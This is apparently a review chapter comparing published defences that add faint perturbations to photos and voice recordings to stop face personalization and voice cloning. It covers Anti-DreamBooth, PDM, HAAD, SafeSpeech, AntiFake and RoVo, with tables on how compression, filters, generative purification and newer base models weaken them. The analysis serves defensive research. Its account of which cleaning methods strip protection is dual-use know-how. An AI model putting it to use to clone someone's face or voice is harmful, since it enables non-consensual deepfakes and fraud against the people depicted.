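*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an imbalance between the person who cloaks a photo and anyone who downloads it. The person cloaking the photo must finish before publishing it, keep the change faint, and compute it against a model that exists at the time. The downloader can choose the processing and the model later, without knowing how the cloak works. Even a downloader who isn't hostile can weaken a cloak by accident with ordinary editing tools.

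Unlike the defender, the abuser also finds out whether the cloak worked, because a model trained on effectively cloaked photos produces distorted faces. If ten cleaning methods each had an independent 20% chance of defeating a particular cloak, an abuser who tried all ten would have an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and each new method would raise it further.

Zhao and colleagues add a reason specific to image generators. A perturbation designed to fool one image classifier stays in the picture when it fails to fool another, but a generator that the perturbation fails to disrupt can redraw the picture without it. The redrawn picture is an ordinary photo that works with any model, including those the cloak would have stopped. Their own cleaning model cut a standard measure of damage to the edited pictures by 50 to 70% across 2,100 edits of pictures carrying six kinds of cloak. These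 tests covered editing single pictures, not training on a face.

### Compression and resizing

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, tested several face cloaks after ordinary processing and after deliberate cleaning. They made one of the cloaks, PDM, which uses a network to generate a cloak in about one second. On the same graphics card, Anti-DreamBooth took 92 seconds per picture and MetaCloak took 28 minutes.

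In one test, researchers cloaked four photos of each of ten people, processed the photos, and trained a LoRA adapter on them. To score the protection, they multiplied the average face match by the share of generated pictures in which a detector found a face. A lower score means better protection.

| Processing before training | No cloak | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
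| None | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Common photo compression | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| A newer compression format | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Shrinking to half size | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Generative cleaning, first method | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Generative cleaning, second method | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The scores without a cloak range from 0.39 to 0.44, so differences of about 0.02 probably mean little. Common compression removed PhotoGuard's large effect and almost all of Anti-DreamBooth's smaller one. MetaCloak, which was designed with such processing in mind, kept its effect after common compression and resizing, but the effect was small to begin with.

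PDM did much better because Park and colleagues simulated compression, resizing and added noise while training it. Without that step, the same network scored 0.21 after common compression instead of 0.12. This training also halved the score after the newer compression format, which it had not included. But each test applied one kind of processing once, and a photo that passes through a messaging app and then a social network may go through several.

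Two other teams report similar losses. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, found that compression and resizing weakened four cloaks, including MetaCloak. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation*, Liu and colleagues measured resemblance and picture quality separately. Compression raised the resemblance score of models trained on Anti-DreamBooth photos from −0.67 to −0.21, close to the −0.13 for uncloaked photos. Picture quality stayed at −0.52, far below the 0.15 for uncloaked photos. The models therefore produced poor but recognisable pictures, which can still humiliate the person shown.

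### Deliberate removal

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four cloaks against an abuser who deliberately cleans the photos. The cloaks were Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC, High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth and DisDiff, which disturbs the link between the caption and the picture. They computed each cloak against the same base model and caption that the abuser would use, which favours the defender.

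Chen and colleagues compared two classes of cleaning. The first combined simple smoothing filters that involve no machine learning. The second consisted of two generative methods, in which a diffusion model that has learned what ordinary photos look like redraws the cloaked photo. The redrawing tends to remove the faint pattern.

After each treatment, a new DreamBooth model was trained and used to generate 30 pictures for each of two prompts. In the table, the face match is measured on pictures generated from the training caption, and the share of pictures without a face is measured on those from a differently worded portrait prompt. The last column of each group gives results for both generative methods.

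| Cloak | Match, cloaked | Match, after filters | Match, after generative cleaning | No face, cloaked | No face, after filters | No face, after generative cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | – | – | 13% | – | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 and 0.66 | 90% | 30% | 30% and 20% |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.67 | 100% | 13% | 23% and 30% |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 87% | 17% | 23% and 13% |
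| High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 and 0.63 | 13% | 10% | 17% and 26% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no cloak kept its protection. The figures for SimAC and DisDiff support this, since even the simple filters fully restored the face. The conclusion is too strong for Anti-DreamBooth against the filters, which recovered about half of the lost match. They also raised a separate face-quality score from 0.10 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 for uncloaked photos. Generative cleaning with one of the two methods raised that score to 0.65.

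The noise from High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth survived cleaning better than that of the other cloaks, as its designers had hoped, but the match was 0.65 even before cleaning, so the cloak gave almost no protection to begin with. Chen and colleagues then added its strong noise to SimAC, but this did not help. The combined cloak left 87% of pictures without a face before cleaning and none afterwards.

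All the figures in the table come from one person's photos. The team repeated the SimAC test on a second person, for whom the share of pictures without a face fell from 97% to zero and the match rose from 0.48 to 0.73. They argue that averages would mislead because scores vary so much between people and prompts. That is a good reason to report each person separately, but it doesn't explain why they give figures for only two. The size of the effect and the agreement with Park and colleagues' ten-person test make the general result believable, though the exact numbers could differ considerably for another person.

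### Can people see a cloak?

Chen and colleagues also argue that people can spot these cloaks. Their enlarged samples show semi-transparent patterns on photos treated with Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and DisDiff, most obviously with SimAC. Photos treated with High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth show fine ripples. An analysis of fine and coarse detail also gave stronger signals for Anti-DreamBooth photos than for clean ones. An abuser who notices the pattern knows that the photo needs cleaning.

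The team neither asked viewers to pick out the cloaked photos nor built a program to do so, and they advise readers to zoom in on the samples. The evidence therefore suggests that the cloak is visible on close inspection, but not that a friend scrolling past would notice it. Visibility probably matters less to the abuser, who will discover the cloak anyway when training fails, than to the person whose portrait carries the stripes.

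Newer cloaks try to reduce the damage. The cloak in *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only 5% of the pixels in a photo and avoids crowding the changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the face match after training was at most 0.15. Choosing the 5% at random instead raised the match from 0.07 to 0.68.

### What the model learns from cloaked photos

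Liu and colleagues go further than their earlier suggestion that cloaks create false associations. They propose that such a faint change spoils the training because the model takes a shortcut. Cloaked photos share both a face and a noise pattern, and the noise is easier to learn, so the model links the rare word to the noise and produces a distorted picture when asked for the person.

Liu and colleagues found that random noise of the same strength did no harm to the training, so the cloak's pattern must matter, not just the amount of change. Yang and colleagues' result with randomly chosen pixels also supports this. Liu and colleagues also used a network that places pictures and captions in a shared space, where a photo of a person normally lies near the words for a person. Cloaking moved the photos away from those words, and a classifier was more likely to label them as noise. This shows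 that cloaks change how a network represents the photo, but not that this change causes the training to fail.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which they changed the training but did not clean the photos. They gave the model a second label that it could attach the noise to, leaving the original rare word free for the person. This raised the resemblance score from −0.27 to 0.16. The gain must come from how the model handled the noise or from some general benefit of the new training method.

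The full method, which also cleans the photos, helps even when the photos were never cloaked, raising resemblance from −0.13 to 0.14. It also steers the finished model away from noisy, low-quality pictures, which would help any model. Results for cloaked photos should therefore be compared with 0.14. Anti-DreamBooth photos reached 0.09, which is close to full recovery. MetaCloak photos reached 0.38, which no explanation based on cloaks predicts. The tests covered only four people, so chance may account for some of this.

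The choice of label also mattered more than the theory would suggest. Of four reported labels, one gave a resemblance score of 0.21 and the others gave −0.13, −0.34 and −0.49. If giving the model something else to associate with the noise were enough, all four should have helped.

Park and colleagues tested a related idea, that a cloak works when it pushes the model's errors in the same direction for every photo. Let r be the network's error on a cloaked photo, meaning its estimate of the noise minus the real noise. Many cloaks try to make r as large as possible. Park and colleagues instead choose one target picture, compute the network's error on it, r*, and steer r towards it. The natural way to do this is to minimise the squared distance between the two:

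‖r − r*‖² = ‖r‖² − 2 r·r* + ‖r*‖²

The abuser's training reduces the first term on the right, so minimising the whole expression partly helps the abuser. Park and colleagues keep only the middle term, which rewards error in the target's direction and ignores error in other directions. They compared the approaches under the same limit on pixel changes.

| What the cloak aims for | Size of the error before training | Score after training (lower is better) |
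|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 40.5 | 0.41 |
| The largest possible error | 57.4 | 0.35 |
| An exact copy of the target's error | 33.2 | 0.36 |
| Error in the target's direction | 52.1 | 0.07 |

The cloak that caused the most error gave hardly any protection. This fits the shortcut theory, because errors that differ from photo to photo give the model no common pattern to attach to the rare word. It may also explain why Le and colleagues got almost no protection when they pulled the model towards a target picture. But a shared direction is not enough on its own, since a cloak that pushed every photo in a direction based on the target picture, rather than the network's error, scored 0.25 with an error of about the same size. Why one direction works so much better than another remains unexplained.

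If this account is right, a cloak may be easy to remove for the same reason it works. Its fine, regular pattern is absent from ordinary photos, which makes it easy for the abuser's model to learn and for a cleaning model to drop. Cleaning, or purification, does not need to recover the original photo. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely reverses such perturbations and usually just smooths the affected areas until the pattern stops working.

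### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues say that HAAD, their cloak aimed at the middle layers of the network, withstands purification. Its protection was modest even before purification. With pixel changes limited to 4 out of 255, the better of its two versions lowered the face match from 0.69 to 0.51, and 90% of the generated pictures still showed a face.

Xu and colleagues then tried two published cleaning methods and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled photos of the person. The score was 83.1 without a cloak and 71.9 with one. One cleaning method raised it to 77.6, recovering about half of the lost resemblance, and the other raised it to 74.6, recovering about a quarter. The researchers conclude that the trained models still failed to reproduce the person faithfully.

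The study used a measure that compares the general content of pictures, and it gives no face-recognition score after cleaning. It also did not clean uncloaked photos in the same way, which matters because the first cleaning method badly damaged the photos. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, the cloaked photo scored 0.99 and the cleaned one 0.35. A model trained on photos this damaged might produce pictures that look less like the person even if no trace of the cloak remained.

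The same gap affects HAAD's tests of ordinary processing. Heavy compression gave a picture-damage score of 39.6, compared with 31.8 for the cloak alone, but the compression probably caused the extra damage. HAAD scored better than four rival cloaks in nearly all of these tests, so the comparison between cloaks is more convincing than the claim that its protection lasts.

Park and colleagues used the more damaging of the two cleaning methods as the first generative method in their test. After it, all the cloaks scored about the same as no cloak. They did not test HAAD, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. However, they were reporting that their own product had failed along with the others, so they had an incentive to look for a better result.

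That cleaning method comes from a 2025 paper on artists' style by Robert Hönig and colleagues, which argues that such perturbations cannot reliably protect artists. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper showed that simple processing can weaken Glaze and Mist, another cloak for artworks. Park and colleagues found a similar effect on artworks. PDM lowered the similarity to the artist's style from 0.41 to 0.15, but after cleaning the similarity was 0.40, the same as for uncloaked paintings.

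#### Designing a cloak around the cleaning

PDM became sturdier when its designers simulated compression, so a defender might try simulating generative cleaning too. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried this for two protection schemes in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. The first was a cloak against an older kind of face manipulation, and its protection survived cleaning on only 17% of the pictures tested. The second was a hidden mark that reveals when somebody has trained a model on a picture. Cleaning reduced its detection rate from 99% to zero, even after the redesign. In both cases the search for a better perturbation stalled early.

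*Shared Vulnerabilities* suggests why it is harder to make a cloak survive generative cleaning than compression. The program that makes the cloak has to calculate how the processing will alter it. Compression barely changes a picture, so the program can treat it as if it did nothing. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for generative cleaning, which noticeably redraws even a clean photo. Park and colleagues think a network like theirs could include generative cleaning in its training, because the extra computation would be done once rather than for every photo. They consider it an open question whether the resulting cloak would survive.

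Pleimling and colleagues cleaned cloaked photos with general image models not built to remove cloaks, and the more capable models removed more. An older open model succeeded against the face-manipulation cloak on 64% of pictures, and a newer one on 78%. Cleaning therefore improves as image models improve, while the cloak on an already published photo stays the same.

### Who ran the tests, and on which models

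The teams had different interests, and they gave the two sides different freedom to adapt.

| Study | Interest | People whose photos it used | Base model for training | Who could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Critics of cloaks | One in the main test, one more for SimAC | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Abuser, with ready-made cleaning |
| Liu and colleagues | Critics here, but the lead author also led MetaCloak | Four | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Abuser, and in one test the cloak |
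| Xu and colleagues | Makers of HAAD | Ten | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Abuser, with ready-made cleaning |
| Park and colleagues | Makers of PDM | Ten in the cleaning tests | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | Abuser, with ready-made cleaning; PDM allowed for light processing |

No team developed a cleaning method specifically against HAAD or PDM, though a determined abuser might. The results for these two cloaks are therefore closer to a best case than those for Anti-DreamBooth, which has been a target since 2023.

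Of these four teams, only Liu and colleagues let the cloak adapt to generative cleaning. When they computed a stronger cloak aimed at their own cleaning step, the average of resemblance and quality after cleaning alone fell from 0.29 to −0.01. In a separate test, photos with an ordinary cloak averaged −0.35 without any cleaning, so the stronger cloak undid roughly half of the benefit of cleaning. When they also used their changed training method, resemblance fell from 0.23 to −0.09, but picture quality rose and the average barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.08. They present the stable average as robustness. A cloak that anticipates a particular cleaning method can evidently do some damage, but the defender would have to guess the method before publishing the photos. The pixel changes in this test were also up to four times those that HAAD allows.

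An abuser may be able to get around a cloak without removing it, by training on a different base model. Park and colleagues computed cloaks against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained on Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model with a new design. Uncloaked photos scored 0.66. Photos with PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and three other cloaks scored between 0.69 and 0.70, so those cloaks gave no protection. PDM gave some protection, reducing the score to 0.46, but it had achieved 0.07 on the model it was designed for. Xu and colleagues show sample pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, with distorted eyes and faces, but describe the result as inconclusive.

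None of these teams trained a face model on an image model released in 2026, although two of the studies date from November of that year. The only evidence on current models is an unfavourable trend among older ones. Among those, the newer models reproduced uncloaked faces better and responded less to cloaks designed for their predecessors.

### Is a weak cloak worse than none?

Chen and colleagues say that current cloaks give a false sense of security, and Pleimling and colleagues use the same phrase. The worry is that people who trust a cloak will publish photos they would otherwise have kept private. Once the cloak fails, they are worse off than without it, because nobody can recall the photos. Both teams show that cloaks fail, but neither studied how people behave when they use one.

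The argument depends on how many people publish photos because of the cloak. Someone who already has a dozen clear portraits online is not much safer for withholding another, since about four are enough to train a model. The extra exposure mainly affects people who would otherwise have published almost nothing.

An invented example compares the copying a cloak prevents with the extra copying that results when people post photos because they trust it. Of 1,000 people who use a cloak, 900 would have posted photos anyway and 100 post only because of the cloak. Abusers try to copy 2% of people with photos online. Without the cloak, they would copy 18 people. With it, they target 20 and copy 15 if the cloak stops a quarter of attempts. The cloak does more harm than good only if it stops less than 10% of attempts, the same percentage as the users who post because of it.

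A cloak might stop that many today, because some people who download photos will not know how to clean them or will not bother. But the figure also has to account for photos that a website has already compressed, and it will fall as image models change while the photos stay online. Even when the total number of victims falls, the 100 newcomers bear a risk they did not have before. The average over 1,000 users is no comfort to someone hiding from a stalker, who is much safer keeping the photo offline than cloaking it.

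Developers will attract more newcomers if they promise that a tool makes photos safe to post than if they describe it as an obstacle to careless copying. Le and colleagues propose that social networks cloak every upload. This would largely avoid the problem if the networks did not advertise it, because people would have no new reason to post.

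## SafeSpeech: altering recordings against voice cloning

People can cloak a recording of their voice before publishing it, just as they can cloak a photo. As with photos, whoever downloads the recording has the advantage, because they can clean the file and choose the cloning model later. Speech also brings difficulties that photos don't. Listeners notice added noise at some moments and miss it at others, phones and streaming services discard part of the sound, and some speech is heard live.

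### Hiding a change in sound

A photo cloak usually limits how far each pixel value may move. A fixed limit works poorly for sound, because a faint hiss that nobody notices during a loud vowel is obvious in the pause after it. Loud sounds hide quieter ones that are close to them in pitch or time, an effect called masking. A psychoacoustic model estimates, for each moment and each band of pitch, how loud an added sound can be before people hear it. A cloak that follows these estimates can make large changes under loud speech and almost none in silence.

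MP3 and similar formats save space by coarsely storing or leaving out sound that is masked by other sounds, so compression may remove the parts of a cloak that are hardest to hear. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz and loses any part of the cloak outside that range.

Live speech is even harder to protect. Someone can wait for a program to compute a photo's cloak before sharing the photo, but phones in the room can record a speaker's words as soon as they are spoken, so the speaker can only play more sound over them.

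### AntiFake: a clone with the wrong voice

AntiFake (2023) is the speech cloak that later researchers most often use for comparison. Many zero-shot cloning models contain a speaker encoder, which turns the reference clip into an embedding. AntiFake alters the clip so that its embedding moves towards that of a person with a very different voice, and the model then speaks in the wrong voice. It computes the change against four encoders at once to improve its chances of working against an unknown encoder.

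Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make two objections to AntiFake in *SafeSpeech*. First, it was designed for zero-shot cloning, but an abuser with a few minutes of speech can fine-tune a model, which usually gives a better clone. Second, a clone with the wrong voice is still clear speech, which a fraudster could use to hide their identity. This objection is weaker, since a fraudster who needs only a clear synthetic voice can use a stock one. SafeSpeech aims to make the clone both unlike the speaker and hard to understand.

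### How SafeSpeech computes a cloak

SafeSpeech's method, Speech PErturbative Concealment (SPEC), uses the open speech generator BERT-VITS2 as its surrogate model. Let x be the recording, δ the change and x′ = x + δ the protected version. A digital recording is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and SafeSpeech changes each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The surrogate receives x′ with its transcript and produces its own version of the sentence, x̂.

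The program compares sounds by their mel spectrograms, written m( ) here. A mel spectrogram is a chart of the energy in each band of pitch at each moment, with bands that roughly follow human hearing. The first part of the objective is

L₁ = ‖m(x′) − m(x̂)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the two charts. In ordinary training, the program would change the model's weights to reduce this error. SafeSpeech leaves the weights alone and changes δ instead, so that the protected recording is already easy for the model to reproduce and offers it little to learn. Anti-DreamBooth does the reverse and makes the model's error as large as possible. Because the surrogate's weights stay fixed, SafeSpeech also avoids the nested optimization that face cloaks have to approximate.

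The second part uses a random noise signal, z:

L₂ = KL(m(x̂), m(z)) + ‖m(x̂) − m(z)‖₁

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Lowering L₂ pushes the surrogate's output towards noise. The program minimises the combination

L₁ + 10·L₂ + 0.05·P

where P penalises audible damage. It measures how much intelligibility the recording has lost and how far its spectrogram has moved from the original. The program adjusts δ repeatedly and keeps every number within the limit.

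L₁ is only one of eight errors that BERT-VITS2's generator learns to reduce. Some of the others, such as the error in predicting how long each sound lasts, depend on the text, so changing the audio cannot affect them. Other models use different sets of errors, but almost all learn to match their output to a recording. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a cloak based on this one error to work on more models. It also took 4.0 seconds per recording instead of 10.3, and raised word errors in BERT-VITS2's clones from 72% to 82%.

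### What SafeSpeech prevented

Zhang and colleagues computed cloaks on BERT-VITS2 and tested them on ten models, five with fine-tuning and five with zero-shot cloning. The recordings came from one audiobook reader and from 18 people who each read about a hundred short sentences.

The researchers had a speech recogniser transcribe each clone and calculated the word error rate, which can exceed 100% because the recogniser may add words. They also measured the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the clone and the real voice, and counted a score above 0.25 as a successful copy. The table gives the fine-tuning results for the audiobook reader.

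| Model | Word errors: no cloak | AntiFake | SafeSpeech | Similarity: no cloak | AntiFake | SafeSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 (the surrogate) | 24% | 49% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 24% | 43% | 58% | 0.59 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21% | 58% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| VITS | 20% | 64% | 93% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GlowTTS | 31% | 98% | 102% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

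SafeSpeech made the clones almost unintelligible on four of the five models, but its advantage in hiding the speaker's identity was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier cloaks like AntiFake cannot withstand fine-tuning, but in their own tests AntiFake kept speaker similarity below 0.25 on four models and just above it on BERT-VITS2.

SafeSpeech worked less well with the 18 speakers. On StyleTTS 2, word errors rose only from 7% to 17% and similarity was 0.27, so the clone was still clear and counted as a copy. On BERT-VITS2, similarity was also 0.27, although word errors reached 80%.

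Against zero-shot cloning, SafeSpeech cut the similarity score from 0.89 to 0.09 on F5-TTS. It was least effective against Fish Speech, which scored 0.30 on protected recordings.

In a listening test with 80 people, clones made from unprotected recordings scored 4.68 out of 5 for quality, while clones made from protected ones scored 1.07. Of the listeners, 98% thought that a protected recording and its original came from the same speaker, but they rated the protected recordings only 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness. Genuine recordings scored 4.76 on the separate question about quality. These ratings suggest that people can hear the change to the recordings, which Zhang and colleagues describe as imperceptible.

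### Attempts to remove it

Zhang and colleagues also processed the protected recordings before fine-tuning BERT-VITS2 on them. Since this was the surrogate, the tests favoured the defender.

| Processing before training | Word errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak, no processing | 24% | 0.60 |
| Cloak, no processing | 100% | 0.20 |
| Simple noise removal | 69% | 0.23 |
| Noise removal with a neural network | 57% | 0.28 |
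| MP3 compression | 94% | 0.26 |
| Removing high frequencies | 98% | 0.25 |
| Generative cleaning | 86% | 0.23 |

No method came close to restoring the voice, though the neural noise remover brought back many of the words. Zhang and colleagues explain that processing damages both the speech and the cloak. But as with the face cloak HAAD, there are no figures for unprotected recordings cleaned the same way, so a gentler method might still recover the voice.

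In another test, the model was trained on five people, only one of whom had protected recordings. It failed to copy that person's voice but copied the other four normally. SafeSpeech therefore differs from tools such as Nightshade, which aim to corrupt the model itself. Further training on clean speech from five new people didn't enable the model to copy the protected voice. However, an abuser is more likely to have clean recordings of the victim, a case the experiments did not include.

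### Protecting live speech

For live use, Zhang and colleagues replaced BERT-VITS2 with a smaller surrogate model. Computing the protective noise for a speaker took 10.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and the full process took 13.9 seconds from receiving the first audio to playing the noise. VSMask, an earlier system for live speech, needed about 300 seconds to prepare for a speaker.

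In the test, a volunteer read aloud in a quiet room while a loudspeaker played the protective noise and a phone 50 centimetres away recorded both. With the noise at 40 decibels, two of three zero-shot models failed to copy the voice, and at 50 decibels all three failed. Ordinary conversation is around 60 decibels, so an audience would hear the noise.

The delay could also give an abuser time to record 8 to 12 seconds of unprotected speech, which is enough for most cloning models to work near their best. The speaker could prevent this by computing the noise in advance from an old recording. In a separate test, a change computed from one clip also protected the speaker's other recordings, with 72% word errors and a similarity of 0.20, though the fine-tuned model was again the surrogate.

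### RoVo: changing the speech from within

In *RoVo*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that speech enhancement, the noise removal common in phone and conference software, largely undoes AntiFake's protection. AntiFake adds its change on top of the waveform, like background noise, and enhancement models are designed to separate noise from speech.

RoVo passes the recording through a neural codec, a network that compresses speech into embeddings and rebuilds the sound from them. It alters the embeddings before the codec rebuilds the sound, so the output is a newly generated version of the sentence with no separate layer of noise to remove. RoVo first changes the embeddings until a cloning model's speaker encoder places the voice close to another person's, then focuses on keeping the change small. Rebuilding a recording without any protective change did little damage, and the result scored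 4.53 out of 5 for quality.

Kim and colleagues cloned the voices of 109 speakers from protected recordings and measured how many clones speaker-verification systems rejected. Protection raised the share rejected by one open system from 22% to 89% for clones made with SV2TTS (2018) and from 7% to 86% for those made with YourTTS (2022). Their headline figure of 99.5% is for YourTTS clones checked by Microsoft's commercial system, which rejected 18% without protection. Microsoft's system also rejected 68% of SV2TTS clones made from unprotected recordings, so SV2TTS was a weak test of the protection.

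After speech enhancement, RoVo kept substantially more of its protection than AntiFake, and attempts to remove RoVo's changes damaged the speech. The tests used enhancement models that remove noise. They did not include generative cleaning, which defeated most face cloaks and does not need to find a separate layer of noise.

### Silence-the-Mimic: a strict hearing limit

AntiFake and SafeSpeech weigh sound quality against protection. A developer has to choose the weight, and the program may need hundreds of steps to reach a compromise. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) instead uses a limit taken from a psychoacoustic model.

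The program divides the recording into small cells, each covering a moment and a narrow band of pitch, and calculates the masking threshold for each cell. If the original sound in a cell is too quiet to hear, the cloak can raise it as far as the threshold. If the sound is audible, the cloak can move it by up to 0.15 either way on a logarithmic scale. For example, with a threshold of 3.0, a cell at 2.0 could rise to 3.0, while a cell at 5.0 could take any value from 4.85 to 5.15. After each step, the program moves any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. Because the cloak can alter audible cells, it is not strictly inaudible. Setting the 0.15 limit to zero would fully mask the change, according to the psychoacoustic model, but weaken the protection.

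Like AntiFake, Silence-the-Mimic moves the speaker's embedding towards another person's. It needs 80 steps, while the earlier methods AntiFake and VoiceGuard need 1,000 and 4,500. It took about 2.2 seconds per recording on average. The advertised speed-up of 45 times is the largest gap measured, against VoiceGuard on a single cloning model. When AntiFake also ran for 80 steps, Silence-the-Mimic was 1.6 times faster, so most of the gain comes from needing fewer steps.

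Xu tested four cloning models, using each model's own speaker encoder to compute the cloak. One verification system rejected between 95% and nearly 100% of the clones from three of the models. It rejected 66% of the clones from the fourth, slightly fewer than with AntiFake or VoiceGuard. Recordings protected with SafeSpeech generally sounded better than those protected with AntiFake or VoiceGuard.

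The results were less favourable on ElevenLabs, whose encoder is secret. The verification systems rejected 72% of clones made from Silence-the-Mimic recordings and 82% of those made from AntiFake recordings, but AntiFake had a lower quality score, 2.30 compared with 3.37 for Silence-the-Mimic.

Xu also tried four simple kinds of processing on one model, and the rejection rate stayed above 91%. Encouragingly, one removed the high frequencies a phone line would lose. The tests did not include generative cleaning or MP3 compression, which is the obvious threat to a cloak that relies on masking.

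### Tests by other researchers

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three speech cloaks developed by other researchers (AntiFake, VoiceGuard and the earlier AttackVC) and proposed a new way to remove cloaks. The tests used six zero-shot models and recordings of 25 people. The results include only clones that fooled at least one of two verification systems when the recording had no cloak. The table shows how many still passed each system with a cloak, before and after purification.

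| Cloak | No purification | Best existing method | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% and 16% | 40% and 45% | 66% and 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% and 11% | 73% and 78% | 75% and 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% and 4% | 66% and 71% | 72% and 83% |

Simple filters and compression did much less than generative cleaning, leaving average pass rates between about 10% and 39%. Fan and colleagues found that existing generative methods remove much of the cloak but also distort the speaker's embedding, and that repairing this distortion recovers more of the voice. In a test with 20 listeners, clones made from the repaired recordings also sounded more like the real speaker. When the researchers computed a cloak that anticipated their cleaning, more than 80% of the clones still passed one of the verification systems.

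Fan and colleagues trained their cleaning model partly on the audiobook collection that supplied the test recordings, though with different speakers. The model might do worse on a noisy phone video.

AntiFake was also less effective against unfamiliar models, even without purification. At most 6% of clones passed on the four models whose encoders it had used, compared with 33% to 46% on the other two.

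Jin and colleagues found more support for SafeSpeech in their benchmark of open models. They computed its cloaks with the same surrogate and limit its designers used, and tested them only on zero-shot cloning. SafeSpeech and a variant without the sound-quality penalty disrupted most of the models more than two rival cloaks did. Noise removal improved the clones only slightly, and they remained clearly worse than those made from clean recordings.

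These findings do not necessarily conflict with Fan and colleagues', because the two teams tested different cleaning methods on different protections. Jin and colleagues used a general noise remover, the same one that Zhang and colleagues had tried. Their result confirms the original test on newer models but does not show what better cleaning would do. Fan and colleagues used stronger cleaning, on older cloaks that only shift the speaker's identity. SafeSpeech also tries to garble the words, which may be harder to repair.

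The closest comparison with the older cloaks is on generative cleaning. Zhang and colleagues tried the existing method that worked best against those cloaks, and it barely helped against SafeSpeech. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the cleaned speech, while Fan and colleagues used zero-shot cloning. Zhang and colleagues also did not try the repair step that made the biggest difference against AntiFake. SafeSpeech may therefore be more robust than AntiFake, but the tests do not fully support its designers' claim of high robustness against advanced attackers. There is even less evidence that RoVo and Silence-the-Mimic are robust to such attackers, and Jin and colleagues did not include either.

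Some of the protection may also disappear as cloning improves, because models that struggle with noise are easier to disrupt with a cloak. When Jin and colleagues added ordinary background noise to the reference clips, about half of the models made hardly any more word errors, while the others got worse. Jin and colleagues recommend making cloning more tolerant of poor recordings, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of cloaks.

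### Who could use a voice cloak

Unprotected samples that are already public are an even bigger problem for voices than for faces, because zero-shot cloning needs only one clip of a few seconds. Zhang, Fan and Xu all assume that the abuser has only protected recordings of the victim, which is rarely true of people who have posted videos, spoken at a recorded event or left a voicemail greeting.

If someone has protected 90% of their public recordings and an abuser tries ten at random, the chance that at least one is unprotected is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Each attempt takes little time, and the abuser can hear which clone sounds right.

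Cloaks make more sense for people who have published little and control what they release. A new voice actor could protect the demo recordings on a public profile and send clean files only to clients who have signed a contract. This would not have helped Lehrman and Sage, who gave their recordings directly to Lovo's staff. An audiobook publisher could protect new titles, and SafeSpeech's resistance to fine-tuning would be useful because an audiobook provides hours of training material. But narrators and publishers are also the least likely to accept audible noise.

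Anyone who cloaks voice recordings should keep the unaltered originals, because the cloaked copies would also spoil a clone that the speaker needed after losing their voice.

For most people, practical obstacles matter more than these choices. Zhang and colleagues have published SafeSpeech's code, but the speed they report requires a data-centre processor, and they ask users to get written permission first. Altering published files also doesn't protect phone calls, where a caller can record several seconds of unaltered speech.

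## Anti-Tamper Perturbation and PersGuard: protections that need the service or the model's maker

Anyone who downloads a cloaked photo can clean it and train a model on the result, and the person in the photo cannot stop them. Four research proposals rely on someone else to intervene. In Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP), a service that trains models for customers refuses cleaned photos. PersGuard and IMMA rely on the maker of a base model to alter it before release so that it resists learning a chosen person or subject. LoRAShield lets a hosting site edit an adapter before other people download it.

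### A mark that breaks when someone cleans the photo

Li and colleagues published Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP) in August 2025. It adds an ordinary cloak, such as Anti-DreamBooth or MetaCloak, and a hidden authorization mark to each photo. The mark is a 32-bit message that the service can read back.

The mark has to survive the cloak, which also alters the photo, and yet break when somebody cleans the file. ATP manages this by giving the two changes separate parts of the picture. The program divides the photo into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine stripes. The strength of each pattern is called a coefficient, and a colour photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. A secret random mask, M, assigns half the coefficients to the mark and half to the cloak:

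protected photo = T⁻¹[M · mark(T(x)) + (1 − M) · cloak(T(x))]

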